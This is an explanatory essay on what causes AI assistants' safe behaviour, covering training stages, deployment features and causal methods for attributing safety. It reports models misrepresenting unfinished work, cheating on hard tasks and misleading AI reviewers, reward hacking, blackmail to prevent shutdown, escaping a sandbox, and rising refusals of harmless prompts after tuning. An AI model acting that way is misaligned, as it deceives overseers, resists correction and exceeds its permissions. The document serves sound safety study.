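# What Makes AI Assistants Behave Safely: Tracing the Causes to Training and Deployment

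## The safe behavior of AI assistants and the features credited with it

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most use of assistants is harmless. They draft letters and explain tax forms, and they usually decline to help with weapons. Researchers disagree about why assistants behave safely. Some credit the human writing that the models learn from, and some credit the safety training that comes afterwards. Others point out that a typical assistant holds a short conversation and can do little besides write text. People cite the good record of today's assistants when they argue about far more capable systems, but what that record implies about those systems depends on why today's assistants behave safely.

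### How developers make an assistant

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Companies seldom publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of training for a family of open models and release a copy of the model from each stage. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In the next stage, called midtraining, they used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. They then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to prepare the models for long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If someone types in a question, it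 may answer or it may add more questions, because either can follow a question on a web page.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Preference optimization uses comparisons between a better and a worse response. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers build a reward function from human rankings and then train the model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward function. In reinforcement learning (RL) generally, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from a program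 that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Safety fine-tuning refers to the examples, comparisons and rewards, at any stage of post-training, that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, be honest and so on. The production model is the version a company releases after all this training.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for another open model, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 100 billion of midtraining, and then SFT, DPO and RL. The stages overlap in content, though. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked-out reasoning into their midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training, so even their base model was trained on text that resembles an assistant's output. A short stage can also have a large influence. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train, 47 for base training and nine for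 post-training, and it became able to hold a conversation during those nine days.

### How people use one

An episode is one continuous run of a model on a conversation or task, from first input to last output. Episodes in chat are short. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) measured two large collections of chat logs and found that nearly 60 percent of conversations in WildChat and over 90 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M were under a thousand tokens, or a page or two of text. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) examined a commercial customer-service assistant and found that the median conversation had three user messages and about a quarter had only one.

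An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so its output has effects outside the conversation. *PersonaForge* (2026) found a median of ten user turns across 16,000 agent sessions. Sessions with a single user turn averaged about ten tool calls, and those with more than one turn averaged about 99.

Many agents can ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's developer interface and its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, the longest unsupervised runs exceeded forty minutes, and experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked wrong. Companies also add safeguards that don't change the underlying model.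 Filters, which are often smaller models, block certain requests or answers, and software or staff monitor the records for signs of misuse.

### What there is to explain

Benign behavior means that a model avoids specified harmful or deceptive actions in specified situations, at a measured rate and regardless of its motives. Researchers usually report the opposite figure, the misalignment rate, which is the share of runs in which a model takes the action defined as misaligned in the test. The choice of situations matters because people who think assistants behave well and people who think they behave badly are mostly describing different situations.

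Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), argues that models already do what their developers intend, and do it better as they grow more capable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, left his job because he saw "no point" in further speculative work on the problem. In his experience, prompting alone rarely makes a model dishonest or malicious; that takes fine-tuning. He also sees less reward hacking than he expected from RL. Reward hacking means collecting the reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task. He writes that when someone asks a model whether it is hacking, it answers yes.

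Garriga-Alonso's favorite evidence is an Apollo Research experiment in which a ChatGPT-powered trading agent, under heavy pressure to make money, received an illegal tip and traded on it. The rate of such trades fell to nearly 0 percent when the researchers added instructions strongly discouraging them, and rose to nearly 100 percent when the instructions strongly encouraged them. He concludes that the model was trying to please an employer whose wishes it had guessed. That is a fair reading, but it supports a narrower claim than "models are good", because the model did as it was told and acted illegally when it had no clear instructions.

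Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, reports nearly the opposite experience in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). Working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between jobs while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the model's summary presented the leftover code as backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not. On some very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Separate AI reviewers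 helped, but the write-ups often misled them too.

Greenblatt's tasks are unusually difficult and hard to check, and his agents run for long stretches on their own. He expects fewer such problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary programming. He has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and he doubts that any coherent hostile goal explains the conduct. He guesses that the cause is RL on hard-to-check tasks, where graders rewarded work for looking finished. He gives about 70 percent odds that these particular problems will shrink greatly within a year, and 45 percent that they will almost disappear. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

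The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Both men find that models generally admit misbehavior when asked directly, and neither reports a model plotting against its users. In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one reader added that current systems do not, for instance, secretly send money to causes they favor, though another reader pointed to exceptions. The accounts do conflict over instructions. Garriga-Alonso holds that a model that knows it should not do something will not do it. Greenblatt cites a rate of about 20 percent for reward hacking by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, on impossible tasks with clear instructions not to hack. That rate is hard to reconcile with Garriga-Alonso's claim.

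They also disagree about how far to trust the companies' measurements. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that models improved markedly between May and November 2025 on automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the transcript. He calls the method very imperfect but the best available. Greenblatt replies that companies tune their models to do well on their own measures, and that Anthropic's published assessments had led him to expect better behavior than he got. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is improving along with capability, but too slowly for the higher stakes. Nobody in this dispute has run both kinds of use through the same tests, so the size of the difference in behavior between them is unknown.

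Assistants seldom commit the specified misconduct in short, ordinary conversations, and they appear to commit it more often on long, hard tasks that nobody can easily check. This pattern is weak evidence about the cause, because a long agentic task differs from a chat in its length, tools, difficulty and the amount of human attention it gets, all at once.

### The candidate features

The most ambitious explanation credits the imitation of human text. Harry Law, in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), argues that a model cannot learn to predict human writing without also learning its norms, such as that a promise binds the speaker and that making an excuse concedes a standard. On this view, post-training only selects among kinds of conduct that the model already learned in pretraining. Law answers complaints like Greenblatt's by arguing that bluffing and corner-cutting are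 what overworked and under-supervised people do, and he interprets even Mythos Preview's escape from a restricted environment onto the open internet this way. But if good and bad conduct both count as inherited from human text, the theory rules out very little. Law recognizes this problem and names two results that would refute him. The first is a base model whose tendency toward human behavior did not vary with the framing of the prompt, which is a weak test because any competent text predictor responds to its prompt. The second is an agent that had never been exposed to human data of any kind and that post-training could align just as easily.

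Leike gives more of the credit to targeted safety training. Several models from the early scale-up of RL often deceived their testers, and most would blackmail people in tests to prevent their own shutdown. His team added some example responses, RL prompts and data for the reward model, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward the rate of this misconduct in Anthropic's tests was "essentially 0". He notes that a malicious version of Claude would be just as easy to make. If so, a modest amount of training after pretraining can determine whether a model is safe or malicious.

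Assistants may also behave safely because they are used in short episodes, with few tools, and under human review. Greenblatt's reports give some support to the role of short episodes. Opus 4.5 often quit when it had nearly filled its 200,000-token context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. Opus 4.6, with a window of a million tokens, tended to quit somewhere between 500,000 and 700,000. Limited tools and human review can prevent harm without changing what the model tries to do. A model with no access to email cannot send a blackmail letter, and a reviewer who deletes the letter does not change the model that wrote it. Experiments on either feature therefore have to count attempts to cause harm as well as the harm done.

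The remaining possible explanation is limited capability. Assistants may avoid serious misconduct because they would fail at it, or people may catch and correct it because they can still follow what the models write. Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" for this second reason. Garriga-Alonso treats low capability as the biggest objection to his own thesis. He answers that models are also too weak to hide their plans, and that their written reasoning has never shown them scheming to take over the world. But a system incapable of takeover would have little reason to think about it, so the absence of such reasoning is consistent with both his thesis and limited capability.

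Each feature predicts a different experimental result.

| Feature | What experiments should find if it does the work |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Base models already behave mostly well when a prompt casts them as assistants, and changing the pretraining text changes their conduct even after identical post-training |
| Safety fine-tuning | Misalignment rates are high without the safety data and fall when developers add it |
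| Short episodes | The same model misbehaves more often as the same kind of task runs longer |
| Few tools | The same model attempts more misconduct once it has the means to act |
| Human review | Attempts rise when the approval step goes, or when the model has reason to think nobody will check |
| Limited capability | Among models with the same training recipe, the more capable ones misbehave more often |

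Several rows could be true together, and if any one of two features would be enough by itself, removing the other will change nothing.

### Why the answer matters for oracles

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines an oracle AI as a system that only answers questions, so that it can influence the world only through its user. Researchers have proposed it as a safer form for a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested further precautions, such as resetting the system after each question so that it could not manipulate a user over many answers. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke described two designs that they considered safe as long as tasks stay episodic; one chooses its answers from a limited list, and the other earns reward only when nobody reads its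 output. A persistent worry is that an unaligned oracle could do great harm through the answer itself, which *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) illustrates with the question of how to cure cancer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom for the view that isolation guarantees little if the system is misaligned. Chat assistants resemble oracles in that they reply in text and usually start afresh with each conversation, but whether their safety record is evidence about a superintelligent oracle depends on what produced it. If the cause is short episodes and a lack of tools, an oracle could keep both, but researchers would still need to show that they restrain a far more capable system. If the cause is human text and safety training, the record applies only to an oracle with similar training, and only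 if that training still works once people can no longer judge the answers. If the cause is limited capability, the record is no evidence that a superintelligent oracle would be safe, because such an oracle by definition would not have that limit.

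## What it takes to show that a feature causes safe behavior

Suppose one company trains its assistant on a lot of safety data, another uses very little, and the first assistant misbehaves less often in tests. The safety data could explain the gap, but so could differences in pretraining text, model size or reward model, which probably also varied between the companies. To show that the safety data made the difference, someone has to change it and keep everything else the same.

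### Setting a feature and observing it

Let F equal 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Let Y equal 1 when a test run contains the specified misconduct and 0 when it doesn't, so that the average of Y over many runs is the misalignment rate. The feature's causal effect on that rate is

E[Y | do(F=1)] − E[Y | do(F=0)]

E stands for the expected value, or long-run average, and do(F=1) means setting the feature to be present while keeping all else fixed. If a safeguard lowers the rate from 40 percent to 5 percent, its effect is −35 percentage points.

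The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who uses it to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher James Woodward explains the difference with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so a low reading is evidence of a coming storm. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the reading no longer depends on the air pressure, and a storm is no more likely than before.

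Comparing two released models can show that a feature is correlated with safe behavior, but not that it causes it. A company that worries about safety may buy more safety data, filter its pretraining text and test for longer before release, so the amount of safety data could predict safe behavior without causing it. Comparing models that share a base model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) points out that Meta's own assistant and Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, both start from the same Llama base model but follow different post-training recipes, so any difference between them could come from any part of those recipes. The paper's main comparison narrows down the cause further because it uses copies of a model from just before and just after the final RL stage. Susceptibility to cues, which are hints in the prompt that favor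 one answer, rose across that stage in 12 of 13 tests.

Even an experiment that deliberately changes a feature can mislead about what the feature causes. Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention: it alone must determine the feature's value, it must affect the outcome only through the feature, it must have no hidden link to other causes of the outcome, and it must leave those other causes unchanged. A drug trial without a placebo fails the second condition, because the experience of being treated may itself help patients recover. Experiments on models need similar controls. *Many Biases, One Circuit* swapped the attention computations in six middle layers to find where the RL stage had its effect. It also swapped random layers, to check whether any disturbance would have changed the model's answers.

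It is hard to remove safety training without changing something else. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version. To make that version, the developers filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then used a reward model to train it to answer every query. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, both versions became misaligned to a similar degree, well beyond the subject of the fine-tuning. OpenAI concludes that safety training made no meaningful difference. But the helpful-only model had learned to answer everything, so comparing it with GPT-4o, which had learned to refuse, doesn't show what happens when safety training is simply missing.

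*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a whole training stage as Y(1) − Y(0). Y(1) is some measure of the actual model's behavior, and Y(0) is the same measure for the model that would have resulted if the developers had skipped that stage but carried out all the later ones. Observing Y(0) would require retraining, which is expensive, so the researchers estimate the effect by working out how the change made by each training step carries through the later steps, then adding up the results for every step in the stage. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the effects as if they simply add, so it is less trustworthy for a stage that changes a model a great deal, as post-training does. The researchers used the method to find stages that introduced false correlations in image classification and toxic text detection, which are very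 different problems from explaining why an assistant doesn't blackmail people.

The definition measures a total effect, which includes everything that follows from the change. Suppose that tools lead an assistant to attempt more misconduct, and that the company responds by adding an approval step that discourages just as many attempts. The tools then have no total effect on the number of attempts, but their direct effect, with the approval step held fixed, is to increase it. Anyone deciding whether the company can drop the approval step needs to know the direct effect.

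### Four claims about the same feature

The claim that a feature such as safety fine-tuning makes assistants safe can mean any of four things. The feature is sufficient if adding it to a model makes the model behave well. It is necessary if the model would behave badly without it. It contributed if it was one of the causes of good behavior in a particular model. It transfers if it would still work in a different model, such as a far more capable one. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the other three.

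Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, turn necessity and sufficiency into probabilities. For a safety feature, their definitions amount to:

PN = P(the run would have been unsafe without F, given that F was present and the run was safe)

PS = P(the run would have been safe with F, given that F was absent and the run was unsafe)

Experiments usually give only a range for the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity, because no single run can take place both with and without the feature. Suppose that 60 runs in 100 are safe without the feature and 95 are safe with it. The feature may have made 35 unsafe runs safe and no safe runs unsafe, or it may have made all 40 unsafe runs safe and five safe runs unsafe. The probability of sufficiency is therefore at least 35/40, or 87.5 percent, and could be 100 percent. The probability of necessity is between 35/95 and 40/95, or about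 37 and 42 percent, since most of the safe runs would have been safe anyway. Tian and Pearl show that the lower figures are exact if the feature never turns a safe run into an unsafe one, but anyone relying on this would have to defend that assumption about safety training.

Pearl argues in *Probabilities of causation* that a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency, and an example from his *Sufficient Causes* (2019) suggests why. A fire starts only when there is oxygen and someone lights a match, so both are necessary. But oxygen is nearly always there and lit matches are rare, so lighting a match would usually start a fire where there was none, while adding oxygen usually would not. Pretraining is a bit like the oxygen. Today's assistants need it to produce any fluent sentences, harmful or harmless, so showing that it is necessary explains very little about why the sentences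 are mostly harmless. Harry Law's theory that models absorb human norms along with human writing is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

Whether something contributed to an outcome is a question about the past. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version, it takes both matches to burn the forest down, and in the other, either match is enough. In the second version, the forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match. If we test for causes only by asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway, we would conclude that neither arsonist caused the fire.

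Halpern and Pearl avoid this result by applying the test under changed circumstances. Roughly, an event caused an outcome if both occurred and the outcome depends on the event once certain other facts are changed, as long as those changes don't interfere with the process that led from the event to the outcome. If the second match had stayed unlit, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first arsonist is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

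Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about exactly how to define a cause. Halpern's revised definition, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), keeps the other facts at their actual values. When either of two matches would have been enough to start the fire, it counts the two together as the cause and each match as only part of it. Halpern adds that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes another approach, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary member of a set of conditions that are together enough to produce the effect. For experiments on assistants, the definitions differ more than the conclusions they lead to. If two safeguards might each be enough to keep an assistant's behavior safe, a researcher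 has to switch one off before testing the other.

Showing that a causal finding transfers to other AI models requires evidence from more than one of them. Halpern and Pearl evaluate every causal claim relative to a particular causal model of the situation, and the same event can be a cause in one causal model but not in another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same RL recipe greatly improved mathematical reasoning in Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, but failed completely on Meta's Llama. It attributes the difference to midtraining, which included plenty of worked reasoning for Qwen but not for Llama, so RL had no habit of self-correction to strengthen in Llama. Someone who had tested only Qwen could have correctly concluded that the recipe worked there and wrongly expected it to work on Llama.

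### Two safeguards that overlap

In a hypothetical example, a model takes a harmful action in 40 percent of test runs with neither of two safeguards, 5 percent with safeguard A or safeguard B alone, and 4 percent with both.

The measured effect of safeguard A depends on which other safeguards are present. Removing A from the finished system raises the rate of unsafe behavior only from 4 to 5 percent, so A looks nearly worthless. But A looks like the whole explanation when a researcher adds it to a model with no safeguards, because the rate falls from 40 to 5 percent. Both experiments are sound. Their results differ because the finished system has a second safeguard, and either one alone prevents most of the unsafe behavior that the other would prevent.

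This is overdetermination, where two causes are each enough for roughly the same result, as with the fire that either match could have started. A and B also interact, meaning that the effect of A depends on whether B is present. A reduces the rate by 35 points without B and by one point with B, so the interaction is 34 points. The overlap remains when the effects are measured as proportions. A alone cuts the rate to an eighth. If B then cut the remainder to an eighth again, the rate with both would be about 0.6 percent, well below the 4 percent in the example.

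In Tian and Pearl's terms, when B is missing, the probability that A is sufficient for a safe run is at least 87.5 percent. When B is present, the probability that A was necessary for a safe run is only about 1 to 5 percent. A company might drop A because of that low probability, and drop B because of the corresponding figure for B. If it dropped both, the rate would go back to 40 percent.

The Shapley value is one way to divide the credit between safeguards. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as an allocation of the contributions of single players in a coalitional game, where players achieve something together. To calculate it, one takes every order in which the safeguards could be added and averages each one's improvement across those orders. Safeguard A improves the result by 35 points when added first and by one point when added second, so its Shapley value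 is 18. B's is also 18, and the two add up to the 36-point drop from 40 to 4 percent.

The average is fair to both safeguards, but it hides what most people want to know. Two more invented cases have the same averages:

| Invented case | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Gain from adding A to nothing | Loss from removing A from both | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 40% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 35 points | 1 point | 18 points |
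| Effects add up | 40% | 22% | 22% | 4% | 18 points | 18 points | 18 points |
| They work only together | 40% | 39% | 39% | 4% | 1 point | 35 points | 18 points |

A company that dropped A would lose almost no protection in the top case and nearly all of it in the bottom one. So a credit of 18 points means little without the four underlying rates.

Statisticians collect those rates with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the features. Changing one feature at a time requires fewer versions of the system, but it can't reveal an interaction. In the top case, removing A alone and B alone would together account for only two points of the 36-point reduction, and a one-point change would take thousands of runs to detect reliably. But a full factorial experiment gets large quickly. Testing two features takes four versions of the system, and testing six, the number of candidate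 explanations for safe assistants, takes 64. Some designs skip half of the combinations or more, but then researchers can't tell certain effects apart and have to assume that those effects are small.

Even removing a feature from the full system and adding it to a bare one can miss its effect. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, discusses causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. Suppose a model has three safeguards, and any two are enough to keep it safe. Neither removing one from the full set nor adding one to a model with none would change the model's behavior. Both tests would therefore show zero effect for each safeguard, even though the three together are the whole reason the model behaves safely.

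A backup can hide a cause in much the same way. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* uses the term "preemption" for cases where two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one operated. When a model refuses a harmful request, the company's filter has nothing to block. If a researcher removes the model's refusal training, the filter starts blocking harmful answers, so users still receive none. Geneticists face this problem when a second gene takes over from one they have disabled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they solve it by keeping the backup gene inactive while they vary the main one, then disabling the main gene and varying the backup. A researcher could likewise turn off the filter before changing the refusal training.

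Real assistants may well have overlapping safeguards. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that Qwen's pretrained models refuse at substantial rates before any instruction tuning, and suggests that their pretraining data contained relevant examples. If so, an experiment that removed refusals from Qwen's post-training would understate the effect they could have on a model that had not been trained on any before.

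### Why the order of training matters

In the invented example, the rate with both safeguards was 4 percent regardless of which one came first. Training stages are different because each one modifies the model that the earlier stages produced. "The effect of RL" therefore means the difference between a model before and after RL, and that difference can change when someone changes the earlier training.

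The clearest evidence comes from mathematics and reasoning. *PRISM* (2026), a study of midtraining across several model families, found that RL after midtraining raised the average score on six benchmarks by 8 to 12 points. RL straight after pretraining was much less effective, and most of those models stayed near zero on AIME, a mathematics competition. But more preparation doesn't always increase the gain from RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL helped most when pretraining had included a few difficult problems. It then raised success on even harder problems by more than 22 points, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct. When pretraining had already covered much of the material, RL added little. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that whether RL gives a model new abilities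 or mainly makes it more consistent depends on the training that came before.

There is less evidence about safety, but training order seems to matter there too. *OrthAlign* (2025) presents a training method designed to stop one goal from interfering with another. A model trained with this method to be harmless and then to be helpful scored 88 percent on harmlessness and 71 percent on helpfulness. In the reverse order, it scored 93 and 62 percent. The score for each goal was higher when that goal came last. *OrthAlign* describes the method as robust to order because the averages are close, at about 80 and 77 percent, but someone who cared mainly about harmlessness would not regard the two orders as equivalent.

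In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on safe text and added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful material, either from the start or after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. When the base models generated text in the usual way, those given the added material after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining were the safest, and a model trained only on safe text was the least safe. When the researchers used a method that steers away from text the model associates with harm, adding the material from the start worked best. A later start also meant less safety material in total, so timing may not explain all of the difference between schedules.

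A more direct test is to give two models with different histories the same final training. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *DANGERLENS* with Qwen models of three sizes. They gave one copy of each model only safety training, on 1,000 examples. They trained another copy on 1,000 harmful responses first, then gave it the same safety training. Afterward, both copies almost never complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench. If the experiment had stopped there, the harmful training would have seemed to have had no lasting effect.

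The researchers then trained both copies on the same new harmful examples. At all three sizes, the copy with the harmful past became unsafe more readily early in this training. Yang and colleagues also looked for a difference before the new training by translating the models' internal states into words and counting how many of the top 20 described harmful goals or methods. The copies with a harmful past generally had more, but the average gap was only about a tenth of a word at the size where it was largest, so I would not rely on that measurement alone. The retraining result is harder to dismiss, at least for these models, which are small and had only brief safety training. It means that two models with the same misalignment rate can have different rates after further training.

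### Why a working remedy doesn't identify the original cause

If developers add training data and a model stops misbehaving, they have shown that the data was sufficient to fix that model. They can easily mistake this for proof that the model misbehaved because its original training lacked that data. But aspirin cures headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin, and the misbehavior may likewise have had another cause, such as a reward that favored bad behavior, which the new data then overrode.

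One objection is that omissions can be causes on the interventionist account of causation, which Woodward defends. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure caused the death, because watering would have prevented it. By the same standard, if adding safety data would have prevented the misbehavior, its absence was a cause. I think that is right, but it also makes the absence of any other remedy someone might invent a cause. In the two-safeguard example, a model with neither safeguard would improve just as much from A as from B, so the absence of each was a cause of its 40 percent rate. These absences don't explain why the model was taking harmful actions in the first place.

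We can single out the gardener's failure to water the plants because we already know how plants work and whose job it was to water them. Researchers often don't know what produced a language model's behavior or what ordinary training would have prevented. Jan Leike reported that some extra training data brought misconduct in Anthropic's tests to almost nothing. That is good evidence about how to fix those models, but Anthropic would need evidence about the training that preceded the fix to show where the misconduct came from.

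The *DANGERLENS* experiment is useful here because the researchers created the training histories themselves. One copy of the model had been trained on harmful responses and the other had not, but after the same safety training both refused almost everything. No one could tell from the refusals which copy had been trained on the harmful responses. To learn what effect those responses had, the researchers had to compare that copy with one that had never been trained on them.

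## Comparing base models with their tuned versions

A released assistant has no comparison copy like the one in the *DANGERLENS* experiment, and the nearest thing to it is usually the assistant's own base model. Researchers take the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as they stood before post-training and as they stood afterward. They run both versions on the same test and subtract:

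effect of post-training = misalignment rate of the tuned model − misalignment rate of the base model

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and tuned versions of two small models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers gave each version 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, and the chat version never did. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate was 85.4 percent for the base version and 2.1 percent for the tuned version.

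Both versions of a model have the same size, design and pretraining text, so none of those can explain the gap. That leaves post-training, which changes several things at once. The Instruct version of Olmo 3, for example, goes through SFT, DPO and RL, and learns to hold a conversation and follow instructions as well as to refuse. Comparing only the base and final models can't show which stage or which data lowered the rate. One stage may even have raised it before a later one brought it down.

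Researchers also use the word "base" loosely. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) compares fine-tuned models with a "base" GPT-4o and finds the base version remarkably well aligned. That model is the one OpenAI released in August 2024, after the company's post-training. A reader who took "base" in its usual sense would wrongly conclude that pretraining alone had made the model safe.

### A base model needs a prompt

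A base model acts as an assistant only when its input makes an assistant's answer the likely continuation. In an early solution described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Askell and colleagues (2021) put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. URIAL, a method from Lin and colleagues (2024), does the same with a shorter fixed prompt that describes the conversation and gives a few sample questions and answers before the user's question.

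A prompt that contains sample answers changes how a base model behaves as well as the format of its answers, because it makes similar answers more likely, whether the samples are careful or always comply. The effect of a prompt can be large. When Qi and colleagues supplied the words "I cannot" as the start of each answer, the harmfulness rate of the Llama-2 base model fell from 68.6 to 16.4 percent. With "I apologize, but I cannot," it fell to 2.1 percent, nearly as large a reduction as Meta's whole post-training achieved, without any change to the weights.

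So a researcher who gives the base model an imitation conversation and the tuned model its normal chat format has changed two things at once. A third run can separate them:

rate(tuned, chat format) − rate(base, imitation prompt)
= [rate(tuned, chat format) − rate(tuned, imitation prompt)]
+ [rate(tuned, imitation prompt) − rate(base, imitation prompt)]

The first bracket is the effect of the prompt on the tuned model, and the second is the effect of the weights with the prompt held fixed. The extra run only requires giving the tuned model the base model's prompt.

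In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) gave the same prompts to the base and Instruct versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used 20 items, each with three wordings. One wording described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, one as a message from a user in a live interaction, and one as a standalone request.

| Wording | Change in refusals from base to Instruct | Change in harmful compliance |
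|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | +33.6 points | −22.5 points |
| Live interaction | +18.6 points | −13.3 points |
| Standalone request | +21.8 points | −13.2 points |

Post-training made the model safer with all three prompt wordings. Its apparent effect on refusals was largest when the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation, nearly twice as large as with the live-interaction wording. The base model refused most often with the live-interaction wording, while the Instruct model refused most often with the evaluation wording. The study is a small pilot, and a single item produced 29 of the Instruct model's 48 harmful answers. A second AI judge only partly agreed with the first.

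Holding the prompt fixed also has a drawback. The base model's responses averaged 433 tokens and the Instruct model's averaged 31, so the judge was often comparing a short reply with a page of loosely related text. With a plain prompt, the base model doesn't really act as an assistant, but a prompt that makes it act as one may also change how safe it is.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) took the other approach and used URIAL. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on StrongREJECT, where a higher score means more helpful answers to harmful requests. The base model scored 52.7 and the Instruct model 2.6. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the scores were 86.2 and 27.1. The paper used a "helpful-only" version of the prompt, which probably pushed the base model toward answering.

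Their capability tests suggest a bias in the opposite direction. The base model solved 4 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 81 percent for the Instruct model, and was far worse at following precise instructions. Yet the two scored almost the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, at 67.6 and 69.1 percent. The base model apparently knew about as much but could do little with that knowledge under this prompt. It may therefore have failed to help with some harmful requests because it was poor at carrying out requests of any kind.

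A base model's alignment prior is the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior it produces when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. This mix changes with the prompt, so a measurement of it means little unless the prompt is also reported.

### Base models have already read about assistants

The comparison also assumes that the base model wasn't trained on assistant material, which was roughly true before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Since then, many chatbot transcripts, articles about chatbots and complaints about their refusals have appeared on the web. Marks and colleagues write that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants adopt. Some developers also add similar material on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did when it included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining.

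A base model that politely declines to help with a crime might therefore be imitating ChatGPT rather than any person. In that case, the refusal comes partly from the post-training of an older model, whose outputs were in the web text used to train the new one. This possibility makes well-behaved base models weaker evidence that human writing makes assistants safe. It also means that the gap between base and tuned models may understate the effect post-training would have on a model whose training data contained nothing about assistants.

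Base models differ before they are tuned. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained each of three base models in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is harmful before responding, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization. They then measured how often each version answered 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, and how often it refused 250 harmless prompts that look harmful.

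| Model and measure | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts answered | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful prompts answered | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
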